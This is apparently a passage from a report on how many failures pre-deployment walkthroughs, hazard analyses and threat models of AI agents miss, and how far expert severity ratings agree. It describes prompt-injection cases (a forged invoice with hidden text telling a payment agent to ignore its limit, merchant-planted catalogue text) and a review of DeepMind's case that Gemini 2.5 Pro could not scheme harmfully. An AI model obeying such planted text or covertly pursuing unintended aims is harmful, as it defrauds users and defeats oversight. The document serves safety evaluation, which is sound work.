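The two studies differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered. The CUE-4 reviewers could click through the website and act as their own test users, whereas the Builder's reviewers had to imagine how the system would respond. The CUE-4 teams were among the best in the profession, while the Builder's reviewers were still learning. The eight CUE-4 teams also pooled their findings, and the Builder's reviewers did not pool theirs. Finally, the hotel website had been in use for a year, so its most obvious faults had probably already been fixed.

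Lauesen and Musgrove limit their result to late reviews by top specialists who can experiment with the product, who try to think of unusual situations, and who are looking at something with few problems that nearly everyone runs into. For early reviews, in which two people, preferably usability specialists, look at a mock-up, their rule of thumb is that the review finds about half of the problems users will have, and about half of what it reports is false. They blame this partly on reviewers going screen by screen, because reviewers cannot try out whole tasks without a working system. They add that developers usually explain the screens beforehand, which hides some of the difficulties a new user would face.

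In a pre-deployment walkthrough of an agent, as in the Builder study, reviewers have documents but no running system. If the team can get experienced reviewers, they may be comparable to those in CUE-4. But experience with agents is harder to find. The CUE-4 professionals had seen many people use websites, while few accountants or security engineers have seen many agents pay invoices. Reviewers also can't use themselves as test subjects, because their own reaction to a forged invoice is weak evidence of what a language model will do with it.

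The specification also becomes outdated quickly. If developers reword an agent's instructions or switch it to a newer model, the agent can depart from the specification as far as the Builder did, and developers may make either change in the week before release.

The 65% from CUE-4 is therefore too high for a walkthrough on paper, while the 13% and 0% from the Builder are probably too low for competent reviewers. The rule of thumb falls between these figures, but it applies to people using screens, and no comparable figure exists for agents. A prudent team would assume that a walkthrough by one or two people has missed at least half of the agent's failures.

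### The "damaged merchandise" critique

The methods' reputations had rested on earlier, weaker comparisons. In *Damaged Merchandise?*, Gray and Salzman (1998) examined five influential experiments from 1991 to 1993 that compared ways of evaluating usability, and concluded that none had adequately shown one method to be better than another. They objected to using these experiments to tell practitioners which method to choose, but did not object to expert reviews as such.

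Gray and Salzman criticized the use of small groups, in which a single unusually good or bad reviewer can decide the result. They called this the Wildcard effect. Suppose three people use one method and find 6 problems each, while three others use a second method and find 6, 6 and 18. The second method averages 10 problems and looks much better, but one person accounts for the whole difference. They recommended larger groups, random assignment, and statistical tests that compare the difference between methods with the ordinary variation between people.

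In one of the five experiments, usability specialists estimated how quickly people could work with an interface. The standard deviation of the estimates was 108% of the average among specialists who had only a specification, and 52% among those who could use the running system. The experimenters also compared the specialists, who had nine years' experience on average, with undergraduates who were using a different method for a class assignment. Some of the specialists worked at their workplace, and some of the students worked in a dormitory.

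Their other main complaint was about what the experimenters counted. Four of the five studies scored a method by the number of problems it reported. That count combines real problems with false alarms and ignores misses, so a reviewer who objected to everything would have scored very well. It is easy to make the same error with agents, because a report of 60 potential failures looks more thorough than a report of 12, though the shorter one may contain more real failures.

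Each of the two studies described above avoids only some of the problems in this critique. Jacobsen and John counted misses and false alarms separately, as Gray and Salzman wanted, but they had only one reviewer on each side, and either could be a wildcard. CUE-4 had enough teams for a statistical test, but it had no independent list of the website's real problems, and its teams differed in much more than their method.

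When some colleagues told Gray and Salzman that poor information was better than none, the two replied that, as practitioners, they would rather rely on their own expert judgment than on information they knew to be bad. That is reasonable for someone choosing a method, but less helpful to a team that wants to know how good expert judgment is, because the bad information was meant to be evidence of that.

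Mackay, in *Triangulation within and across HCI disciplines*, welcomed the critique but was more hopeful. She argued that no single study can rule out every source of error, and that natural scientists do not expect one to. They rely on different people repeating the work in different settings, which researchers in human-computer interaction rarely did. She also called for triangulation, which means measuring the same thing with several techniques. Laboratory experiments are precise but artificial, while field studies are realistic but hard to control, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a larger study of either kind.

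Researchers did not take up this program widely. More than a decade later, *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes* described research on assessing evaluation methods as in crisis, with fewer papers on the subject at the field's main conference. This is one reason the evidence on expert reviews is still thin and studies from around 2000 still matter.

### Is an unobserved prediction a false alarm?

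When a reviewer predicts a problem that no test user has, the reviewer may be wrong, or the test may have been too small. Jakob Nielsen reported that user tests confirmed 17 of 40 core problems that a heuristic evaluation had found. He maintained that the other 23 were still usability problems, and that the test had not shown them because of the particular users who took part.

Gray and Salzman had some sympathy with this, since user tests miss problems too. But they pointed to two 1992 experiments by Bailey, Allan and Raiello that had tested it in practice. The researchers built several versions of a system called Mantel and gave each one to five users. One version fixed all 29 problems that a heuristic evaluation had identified. Another fixed only two problems, which the researchers had found by watching people use the original. Users did better with the two fixes than with the original,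 but they did no better with all 29 fixes than with the two. A second experiment, with a graphical interface and 43 predicted problems, had the same result.

Gray and Salzman concluded that heuristic evaluation may produce many more false alarms than real findings. They admitted that the experiments measured only the total time users took, which would not reveal a problem that annoyed people without slowing them down. The groups of five were also small by the standards Gray and Salzman had set for other studies, so the experiments could have missed modest improvements.

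Jacobsen and John avoided much of the dispute by counting a prediction as a false alarm only if users met the exact situation and had no trouble with it. Two of the programmer's predictions were false alarms by this definition, including a complaint about the shape of the cursor over program code. Six more were left unresolved because they concerned functions that no user had tried. If Jacobsen and John had treated every unconfirmed prediction as false, the programmer would have had eight false alarms, and his validity would have dropped from 75% to 43%.

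They also rejected the opposite extreme, in which anything an evaluator calls a problem is a problem, so an evaluator can never be wrong. Developers usually know of more problems than they have time to fix, and each repair may introduce a new one, so they need some way to dismiss some predicted problems.

Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch, in *Falsification Testing for Usability Inspection Method Assessment*, likewise argue that false predictions can be identified accurately, despite what defenders of inspection methods claim, but that this takes a test that deliberately puts users in the predicted situations. *Understanding inspection methods*, by Cockton and Woolrych, describes such a study. Ninety-nine analysts, working in groups, carried out heuristic evaluations of the drawing editor in an office application. The researchers then designed user-test tasks to test every predicted problem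 thoroughly, and found that 65% of the predictions were false. That is about twice the 32% in CUE-4, where nobody had designed the tests around the reviewers' predictions and unconfirmed findings may have gone untested.

Only the narrow definition is safe for an agent. Usability researchers can reasonably ignore a problem that none of eight users had, since it is probably rare or mild, but a rare failure of the invoice agent could cost more than all the common ones together. A team therefore needs to test the agent with a forged invoice before dismissing the warning about changed bank details.

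Even then, one good result is weak evidence against the prediction, because the agent may act differently the next time. If it pays the fraudster in one run out of twenty, ten trials will all go well about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). A team that relied on ten trials to decide whether the prediction was a false alarm would quite likely miss a real failure.

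## How complete are hazard analyses and threat models?

Usability reviewers mostly look for things that confuse people or slow them down, while engineers and security specialists use paper methods designed to find failures that injure people or let attackers in. The few available measurements give little evidence that these methods miss less than usability reviews do. Of 22 reported drug incidents, only 13 were of types that two hospital teams had foreseen. Student teams that worked from a catalogue of security threats overlooked almost two-thirds of the threats that applied.

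### Four ways to step through a system

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team starts from a map of a process or a list of components and asks how each step or component could fail, why, and what would follow. The team then scores each failure for severity, probability and how hard it would be to notice, and multiplies the three scores to rank the failures. For the invoice agent, one step would be matching an invoice to an order, and one failure would be matching it to an order the company has already paid for.

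Chemical engineers at ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. As Pasman and Rogers explain in *HAZOP*, a team goes through a plant's drawings section by section and considers how conditions could deviate from what the designers intended. The team uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to think of deviations, then looks for the causes and consequences of each. For the agent's payments, "more" might lead someone to think of a duplicate payment.

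Nancy Leveson of MIT created systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts identify who or what controls each part of a system, then consider four ways each control action could be unsafe. The controller might fail to take the action when it is needed, take it when it is harmful, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. The method is meant to catch accidents in which every component works correctly. For example, an agent might pay an invoice that is on hold, treating it as overdue, because the accounting system correctly lists it as unpaid and the agent follows its instructions.

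STRIDE is Microsoft's method for finding security threats. Analysts draw a diagram of the system's users, processes and data stores, and the data that flows between them. They check each element for up to six kinds of threat, whose initials form the name: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining access one should not have). The forged invoice would be spoofing. A catalogue breaks the six kinds down into specific threats.

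### Two hospitals and one process

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked two FMEAs of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Two teams from different hospitals in the same English NHS trust had each carried out one of the analyses in 2009. The teams identified the same main steps, which also matched what a researcher saw on the wards.

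Each team listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, according to Westgard's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012), which summarises the researchers' earlier comparison. The any-two agreement was about 20%, somewhat below the median of 27% in Sauro's usability compilation. The teams had a good map of the process and largely agreed on it, so most of the disagreement must have arisen when they imagined what could go wrong.

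Shebl and her co-authors then searched the trust's database for incidents from January 2006 to January 2009. Of the 22 incidents within the scope of the analysis, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the nine missed incidents were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. In the other two, someone had written the wrong route for the drug on the patient's chart.

Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and staff do not report everything that goes wrong, so the database cannot show how many of the teams' other predictions were false alarms. But the test was easier than a real forecast, because the incidents had happened in the teams' own hospitals before the teams met, and someone could have looked them up.

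An invoice team could easily make the same kind of omission. Its members may worry about payments to the wrong account but forget that the agent might not pay a supplier at all, and that the supplier might then stop deliveries. The guide word "no" in a HAZOP, or the first of the four STPA questions, would at least prompt them to consider a missed payment.

### Chemical plants and later accidents

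US regulators have required hazard analyses for certain dangerous chemical processes since the early 1990s, so many analyses can be compared with later accidents. Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, used US Chemical Safety Board investigations to argue that plants kept misapplying the methods, which left hazards undetected or unappreciated. Pasman and Rogers write that many accidents followed scenarios nobody had thought of in the early analysis.

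These accounts show that serious misses happen, but they can't be used to estimate what share of hazards teams miss. Investigators start from accidents, and if a HAZOP team finds a hazard and engineers remove it, there is no accident to investigate. A team that found 95 of a plant's 100 hazards and a team that found 50 could each be investigated because of one fatal omission.

Practitioners have offered estimates instead. Tew and Bridges (2017) estimate in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards of start-up, shutdown and online maintenance. But their consultancy, the Process Improvement Institute, claims that HAZOPs find nearly all major accident scenarios if the leader and team are expert, the drawings are reasonably up to date, and the team analyses start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately. It says that when its own HAZOPs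 missed something, the usual reason was that the client had not agreed to the start-up analysis.

The consultancy earns money by leading HAZOPs, so it has an interest in both figures. The optimistic claim is also hard to refute, because one can blame almost any missed hazard on an unmet condition. The plant is still exposed to a missed hazard, even if the team missed it only because they had no time to consider it.

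The gap that Tew and Bridges describe is still plausible, because analysts naturally examine a system in its normal state. For the invoice agent, they might neglect an outage of the accounting system, the day developers switch to a new model, or the first week, when the agent has no payment history to compare with. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. A team that runs out of time can at least record that it did not consider the outage.

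*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification* (2025) found that the completeness of the safeguards recorded in HAZOPs varied significantly with the facilitator's experience. Knowing that a company has done a HAZOP is therefore weak evidence about what the HAZOP covered.

Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the older methods are at fault because they rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Teikari's 2014 review of the methods for VTT, a Finnish research centre, gives this some support. It reports that in some systems STPA had revealed faults that the traditional methods had missed. This is good evidence that the older methods were incomplete, but it does not show how much STPA misses.

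### Threats missed with the catalogue at hand

STRIDE is a better test of whether prompts are enough, because its catalogue names specific threats. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three years for *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. In the first two years, ten teams analysed the design of a system for publishing digital newspapers, using about 50 pages of documentation. Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied and checked each team's report against them. A team needed only one valid example of a threat, anywhere in the system, to receive credit for it.

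The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average validity was 81% and average thoroughness was 36%. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with login and access controls, with validity of 76% and thoroughness of 31%. Like the programmer in the Builder study, the teams were mostly right in what they reported but missed most of what was there.

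Teams varied widely around these averages. The best team found 53 of 55 applicable threats but also reported 15 incorrect ones, while the worst found 8 of 60. The nine teams below the best averaged 29% thoroughness. The number of correct threats a team found had no clear relation to the hours it spent.

Scandariato and colleagues looked for particular threats that the teams regularly forgot and found none. They had the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty and did not seem to realise how much they had missed, so a team like this would probably hand over its report with some confidence.

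Professionals might do better, although the students had three lectures on the subject and most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly had no more than two hours of training. The benchmark also favoured the students because it contained only threats from the catalogue, so they were not penalised for missing attacks that the catalogue's writers had not foreseen. This is a bigger problem for agents, because a catalogue for conventional software is unlikely to mention an invoice with a hidden sentence that tells the agent to ignore its payment limit.

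### The same risk with a different attacker

The list of applicable threats also depended on what each team assumed. One team assumed that the publishing system had unlimited storage, which ruled out some denial-of-service threats. Another assumed that the system shared its storage with other systems, which added ways for information to leak. Both teams wrote down their assumptions, so the experts could adjust the scoring. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, point out that in practice analysts leave such assumptions implicit.

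AI companies make very different assumptions about attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the safety policies twelve developers had published by April 2026. These policies cover people who misuse a model to build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, not people who attack an agent, but the same difficulty arises in both cases.

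Amazon's policy describes a moderately skilled cyberattacker, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Magic's describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Google DeepMind's refers to well-resourced state actors. Five of the twelve developers describe no cyberattacker, and others use labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Two companies could therefore both report a low risk of cyber misuse but mean different things.

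The choice can change the result enormously. Zhang asks whether an evaluator should count a model's success over 5 attempts or over 100, since the answer depends on the attacker's time and money. Suppose that a forged invoice fools the payment agent 2% of the time, and that each attempt is independent. The probability that at least one forgery succeeds is:

$$1 - 0.98^{5} \approx 10\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

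One team might assume a casual fraudster who sends five forgeries, and another might assume a criminal group that sends a hundred, yet both would call the result the risk of invoice fraud. The attacker's access also matters. A clerk who phones the supplier on the number already on file can stop an outsider who can only send email, but not an employee who changed that number the week before.

### Why is code easier to review?

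Lauesen estimates that good program reviewers find around 90% of bugs, far above nearly all of the figures for hazards and threats. Code reviewers can see everything they are reviewing, but that may not explain the gap, because reviewers of written requirements can too, and they find a much smaller share of the problems.

In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta had 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies inspect two short specifications in teams of three. The specification for a water-level monitor had 42 known faults, and the one for a car's cruise control had 26. Some teams used no particular method, some used a checklist, and in the rest each reviewer followed a different "scenario". In this experiment, a scenario was a set of procedures for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types, rather than a story about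 how someone uses the system.

| Share of known faults found | Water-level monitor | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| No particular method | 24% | 27% |
| Checklist | 17% | 15% |
| Scenarios | 43% | 33% |

Each percentage is an average of only two teams, but reviewers using scenarios also did better in an earlier experiment with 48 graduate students. On his University of Maryland page, Porter says that other groups have repeated the work and got consistent results, and that scenario reviewers were no worse at finding faults outside their assigned class. The checklist did not help in either experiment. A reviewer with a long list of general questions still has to work out how to answer them, and the cognitive walkthrough had the same weakness.

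Even the professionals who used scenarios missed more than half of the known faults. They had only two hours per specification and had just learned its formal notation, so they might have done better with more time and practice. But requirements are also harder to review than code in one important respect, because many of their faults are omissions, such as a missing function or an unstated time limit, and reviewers can't find these just by looking for errors in the text.

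Code also has omissions, but it largely determines what the program will do, so a reviewer can choose an input, trace it through the code line by line and work out the result. A specification allows many different programs, and the developers may build one that doesn't match it, as they did with the Builder.

An agent is partly code. If its payment tool rejects any account number that is not on file, a reviewer can read the tool's code, trace what happens to the forged invoice and confirm that the payment fails. Reviewers may come close to Lauesen's 90% on this part of the system.

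The language model that decides when to use the tool is different because its behaviour comes from training, and no reviewer can trace an invoice through its billions of numerical weights to see what it will do. It may also treat the same invoice differently on another run. The agent's written instructions can mislead reviewers because they look like a program. An instruction to hold suspicious invoices does not determine what the agent will do the way a rule in the payment tool does, so a reviewer can only predict its effect, even if the wording is perfectly clear.

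A more systematic procedure does not remove this difficulty. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a language model writes an STPA while a program makes it consider all four types of unsafe action for every control action. The program ensures that the model enters something for each type, but the model may still enter the wrong failure. Similarly, the students missed threats even though their catalogue had a category for each one.

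None of these studies measured how many failures a hazard analysis or threat model of an AI agent missed. Researchers could measure this by analysing an agent on paper, then running it many times and counting the failures that the analysts had not listed. Until someone does, the 36% for STRIDE and the 59% for FMEA are only analogies, and they probably overstate how complete an analysis of an agent would be. The students had a fixed design and a catalogue of the threats that would count, and the hospital teams analysed a process that their own staff carried out every day, but reviewers of a new agent have neither advantage.

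## Do experts agree on how serious an AI failure is?

A walkthrough team has to rate how serious each failure is, because those ratings determine which failures block a release. Whether experts agree seems to depend on what they are asked to rate. Three psychiatrists rated chatbots' answers to people in distress and barely agreed on which answers were worse. But when eight people scored threats to an AI payment system, 111 of their 120 ratings matched the severity band an earlier rater had given the same threat.

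### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. Three certified psychiatrists rated each of the 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm, empathy, and how clearly the answer explained the limits of an AI. The psychiatrists used a detailed rubric, and first spent 90 minutes practising with it and discussing their differences.

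The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or error. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, it was below 0.40, the usual cut-off for poor reliability, on every factor. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening, and was 0.186 for severity of harm.

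On average, the ratings differed from the mean of the three by only about half a point. But the answers differed so little from one another that this was enough to change which ones looked most dangerous.

Experts disagreed most about the answers with the highest stakes. The average deviation was 0.60 points for answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 for answers about ADHD. The difference between the suicide and ADHD answers is probably not due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

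The psychiatrists also hardly distinguished how bad a harm would be from how likely it was: their ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.91. Methods such as FMEA multiply severity by probability, so if reviewers base both scores on one overall impression, the result largely counts that impression twice.

These were single chat answers, not agent actions. A psychiatrist has to guess what an unseen person will do after reading an answer, whereas a payment by the invoice agent has a definite amount and recipient. But some agent failures also depend on how people react, such as when a clerk stops reading the agent's requests for confirmation.

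### Eight raters and 25 threats

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's rules for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf, and lists 48 threats. In one, a merchant plants text in a product catalogue that leads the agent to seek permission to spend more than the user intended. One rater scored all 48 threats. Eight others, from universities and industry, then completed two practice examples and independently scored a sample of 25. Five of these threats had all eight raters, and the other 20 had four each.

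None of the eight chose a severity band. For each threat, they answered 11 questions from CVSS, a standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities, such as whether the attack requires a user to do something. They also marked ten features of AI agents, including autonomy, memory and tool use, as absent (0), partly present (0.5) or fully present (1). The researchers converted the first set of answers into a CVSS score out of 10, added up the second set, and combined them:

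$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{CVSS} + \text{agent features}}{2} \times 0.97$$

The factor of 0.97 reflects the assumption that attackers have demonstrated the threats but not yet used them in practice. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The planted text had a CVSS score of 8.3 and 6.5 points for agent features, which gives a combined score of 7.2, rated high.

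The eight raters chose the original band in 92.5% of their ratings. Their agreement with one another was 0.984 on Gwet's AC2 (95% confidence interval 0.963 to 1.000). AC2 gives generous credit for choosing a neighbouring band, and it stays high when most threats fall into the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.802 (interval 0.520 to 0.978). Agreement was probably good, but 25 threats are too few to estimate it precisely.

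Two raters can also disagree about several features and still produce the same band, because changing one agent feature by half a point moves the formula's final score by only about 0.24, and the medium band is almost three points wide. Near a boundary, however, one small disagreement can change the band. If a rater had marked one feature of the planted-text threat half a point lower, its score would have been 6.9, or medium.

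Raters can also agree on a score that poorly reflects the damage an attack could do. In the simplest version of the system, an attack that reuses an old payment authorisation has a CVSS score of 8.9, just short of critical. It gets only 4.0 for agent features because it relies little on how the agent behaves, so its final score is 6.3, or medium. A company that blocked releases only for high-severity threats would still release an agent vulnerable to this attack, even if raters answered every question correctly.

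Agreement on a supplied list also doesn't show whether threats are missing from it. In a separate test, Aviv and colleagues compared their catalogue with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to write a STRIDE analysis. Its 124 threat descriptions at least partly covered 32 of the 48 threats in the catalogue. Two outside annotators judged that the other 16 were all valid threats in their own right. If the eight raters had worked from STRIDE-GPT's list, they might have agreed just as closely, and no agreement statistic would have shown that 16 threats were missing.

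STRIDE-GPT found nothing missing from the catalogue, which is mildly reassuring. But both analyses used the same description of the protocol, so they may have missed the same things.

### Why did one group agree and the other not?

Both groups had a rubric and some practice, so the difference cannot simply be that only one had guidance. The choice of statistic isn't the main reason either, since Krippendorff's alpha for all the psychiatrists' ratings together was only 0.147.

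A more likely explanation is that the rubrics required different kinds of judgement. The payments raters answered narrow questions about an attack that someone had already described, on a system with a fixed design, and a formula turned their answers into a severity. The psychiatrists had to make broad professional judgements themselves, such as how severe the harm from an answer could be.

Clinicians can agree about mental health when the questions are narrower. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. The rating form had 30 items about particular behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.77. However, all six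 worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback between rounds, so they may have shared more assumptions than three psychiatrists with deliberately varied backgrounds.

When two of these clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which accounted for 27.5% of disagreements. The scoring rule may explain this, because the worst behaviour a clinician recorded determined the rating. If one clinician noticed that the chatbot had failed to give a crisis line and another did not, their ratings could be at opposite ends of the scale. An apparent dispute about severity may therefore begin with one person missing a problem, as reviewers often do when they draw up their own lists.

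People also agree fairly well when judging agents' recorded actions. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators using safety criteria written for each case gave the same verdict on 210 of 216 runs by computer-using agents, though this figure is not corrected for chance agreement. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts sorted 198 outputs of phone-using agents into safe, unsafe and failed, with a kappa whose 95% confidence interval was 0.69 to 0.85.

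Identifying how an agent failed is harder than identifying the type of harm. For *ATBench* (2026), three annotators classified 50 unsafe agent runs. On average, they matched the benchmark's final label for the type of harm 85% of the time, but its label for how the agent had failed only 67% of the time.

All these annotators could see what the agent had done, whereas walkthrough reviewers have to imagine it and may imagine different things. If one reviewer pictures a single fraudulent payment and another pictures a year of them, they will rate the same listed failure differently, even if they agree on how serious fraud is.

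### How often do researchers report agreement?

Readers of agent evaluations often cannot tell whether different raters would have reached the same verdict. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reviewed 55 papers, most of them about evaluating agents or the judges that score them. Twenty-six gave no recognised statistic for agreement between raters. Another five gave only raw percentages, so 31 of the 55 did not correct for agreement by chance.

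These counts are not an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose papers to illustrate different kinds of error. Five of the 26 papers had no ratings to report on. Others scored agents with a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, so no second rater could disagree. Such a rule gives the same verdict every time, but that verdict can still be wrong.

Caban proposes that ratings used to decide on deployment should have an alpha of at least 0.80. The payments raters only just reached this threshold, and their confidence interval extends far below it. The psychiatrists' alpha was well under 0.80.

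### Error or principle?

Caban takes the psychiatrists' low agreement as a sign that the researchers had not specified precisely enough what the ratings should measure. Jafari and colleagues argue instead that the psychiatrists held incompatible principles, which more practice or a better rubric would not reconcile.

The ratings on boundaries are the best evidence that the experts disagreed on principle, because the disagreement is too regular to come from carelessness. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A rated 4. C explained in an interview that an answer earned a high score only if it reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

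The evidence on the other factors is weaker. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the ratings don't show how consistent each psychiatrist was. The interviews took place after the rating, so the experts may have given tidier reasons than the ones they actually used. The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another. Expert C gave the highest scores on these scales, which could mean C found the answers either the most dangerous or the least.

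People can be inconsistent with their own earlier judgments. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score vulnerabilities. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% changed the severity of at least one. They probably made mistakes or read the same description differently, rather than changing their principles.

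The researchers deliberately chose awkward cases, so everyday scoring may be more consistent. In one case, about 60% of users classed a flaw triggered by opening a malicious PDF as a local attack, and 40% as a network attack. The official examples class it as local, but 30% of the users had never read any CVSS documentation. Disagreements like this are errors, and better training could remove many of them.

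A rubric can also remove a disagreement of principle, but only if its designers choose a side. Under the rubric that Bentley and colleagues used, a chatbot that fails to remind users it is an AI is "suboptimal" but has low potential for harm. This rule largely settles the dispute between Experts A and C before anyone starts rating. Clinicians could apply it consistently even if half of them thought it was wrong. The alpha of 0.77 therefore shows that experts can apply a shared standard, but not that they would have chosen it.

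### Should a team average the ratings?

If raters disagree because of independent errors, averaging makes sense, because the errors partly cancel out. When *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average of *k* raters is:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

For the psychiatrists' ratings overall, *r* was 0.269, so the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.525. A reliability of 0.80 would require 11 psychiatrists. For boundaries and disclaimers, *r* was 0.087, so the same reliability would require 42.

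But even 42 psychiatrists would establish only what psychiatrists think on average. If half of them shared A's standard and half shared C's, the average would reliably be close to 3, which matches neither standard. Jafari and colleagues therefore regard averaging as a policy choice, and recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour by the system.

Suppose the invoice agent sometimes pays small invoices to new bank accounts without asking a clerk to phone the supplier. A security engineer rates this 5 out of 5, because the company should never send money to an unverified account. A finance manager rates it 2, because the likely losses are smaller than the cost of the phone calls. The average is 3.5, so if the company blocks releases at 4, it will release the agent even though nobody has decided whether to accept small frauds. Someone with the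 authority to accept those losses should decide after seeing both ratings and the reasons for them.

The manager might instead have given a 2 because she wrongly believed the agent could make only one such payment a day. A colleague could then correct her, and she could rate the problem again. The team can tell the two situations apart only if it asks for reasons before combining the scores.

Raters may also agree on priorities but not on what is acceptable. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, four annotators ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their median ratings of how harmful the prompts were ranged from 2 to 4. A team with ratings like these would know what to fix first, but not whether the worst remaining problem should stop the release.

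The rule for handling disputed cases can change the result as much as the ratings do. *DisaBench* reports that 17.5% of the cases on which both annotators agreed were harmful. After a fifth person ruled on the 143 disputed cases, 23.6% of all cases were counted as harmful. That share would have been about 13% if every disputed case had been treated as safe, and 40% if every one had been treated as harmful. A team should therefore choose its rule before it sees the ratings, because otherwise it may choose the one that lets the agent pass.

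## What have outside reviews of AI safety cases found?

Outside experts have reviewed several written arguments that the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, are safe enough to use. The experts found serious gaps in some of these arguments, but nobody knows how many dangers the experts missed. One review covered Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a longer series covered Anthropic's Claude models.

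The reviewers worked much as walkthrough reviewers do, but they started from a safety case or similar report in which the developer had already chosen which dangers to discuss.

### Finding a path around the argument

In a safety case for the invoice agent, a developer might claim that the agent cannot send money to a fraudster. The argument would be that a fraudster needs the agent to pay a new account, and that the payment tool rejects any account not on file. The evidence would be tests of the tool.

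A reviewer can question the tests or look for a path to the same harm that the argument does not cover. For example, a fraudster might persuade someone in the purchasing department to change the account on file for a supplier. The agent would then pay the new account, even if every test of the tool was sound. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, because it can defeat the claim if nobody answers it.

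DeepMind's 2025 argument was about scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developers did not intend. The company argued that even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had such aims, it could not cause severe harm when used internally. The argument's premise was that the model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind tested for both abilities and concluded that the model was not capable enough in them to cause severe harm. If the premise and the test conclusions are true, the claim follows, so a critic has to cast doubt on one of them.

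### Six reviewers and a published paper

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) describes how six people reviewed the safety case. Each worked about one day a week for three months, so the review took roughly four person-months in total. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI evaluations, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified the safety case's main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

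The reviewers first studied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. Each then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts. Next, they worked through the argument in a fixed order, checking its scope and logic, modelling the system, and brainstorming ways it could lead to severe harm. They developed four of these risk pathways in detail. Finally, they weighed DeepMind's evidence and wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case fails.

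The reviewers had trouble working out what the safety case covered. "AI model" could have meant the trained model alone, or the model with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Gmail, Android and Search. A reviewer of the invoice agent would have the same difficulty if the specification did not make clear whether the agent could make payments or only draft them.

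DeepMind's paper also did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind argued that an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, by comparing it with employees, who it said cannot cause such harm under ordinary oversight unless they are extremely good at avoiding detection. The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm without that skill.

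In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made a bad change without needing stealth, and the usual controls did not stop it.

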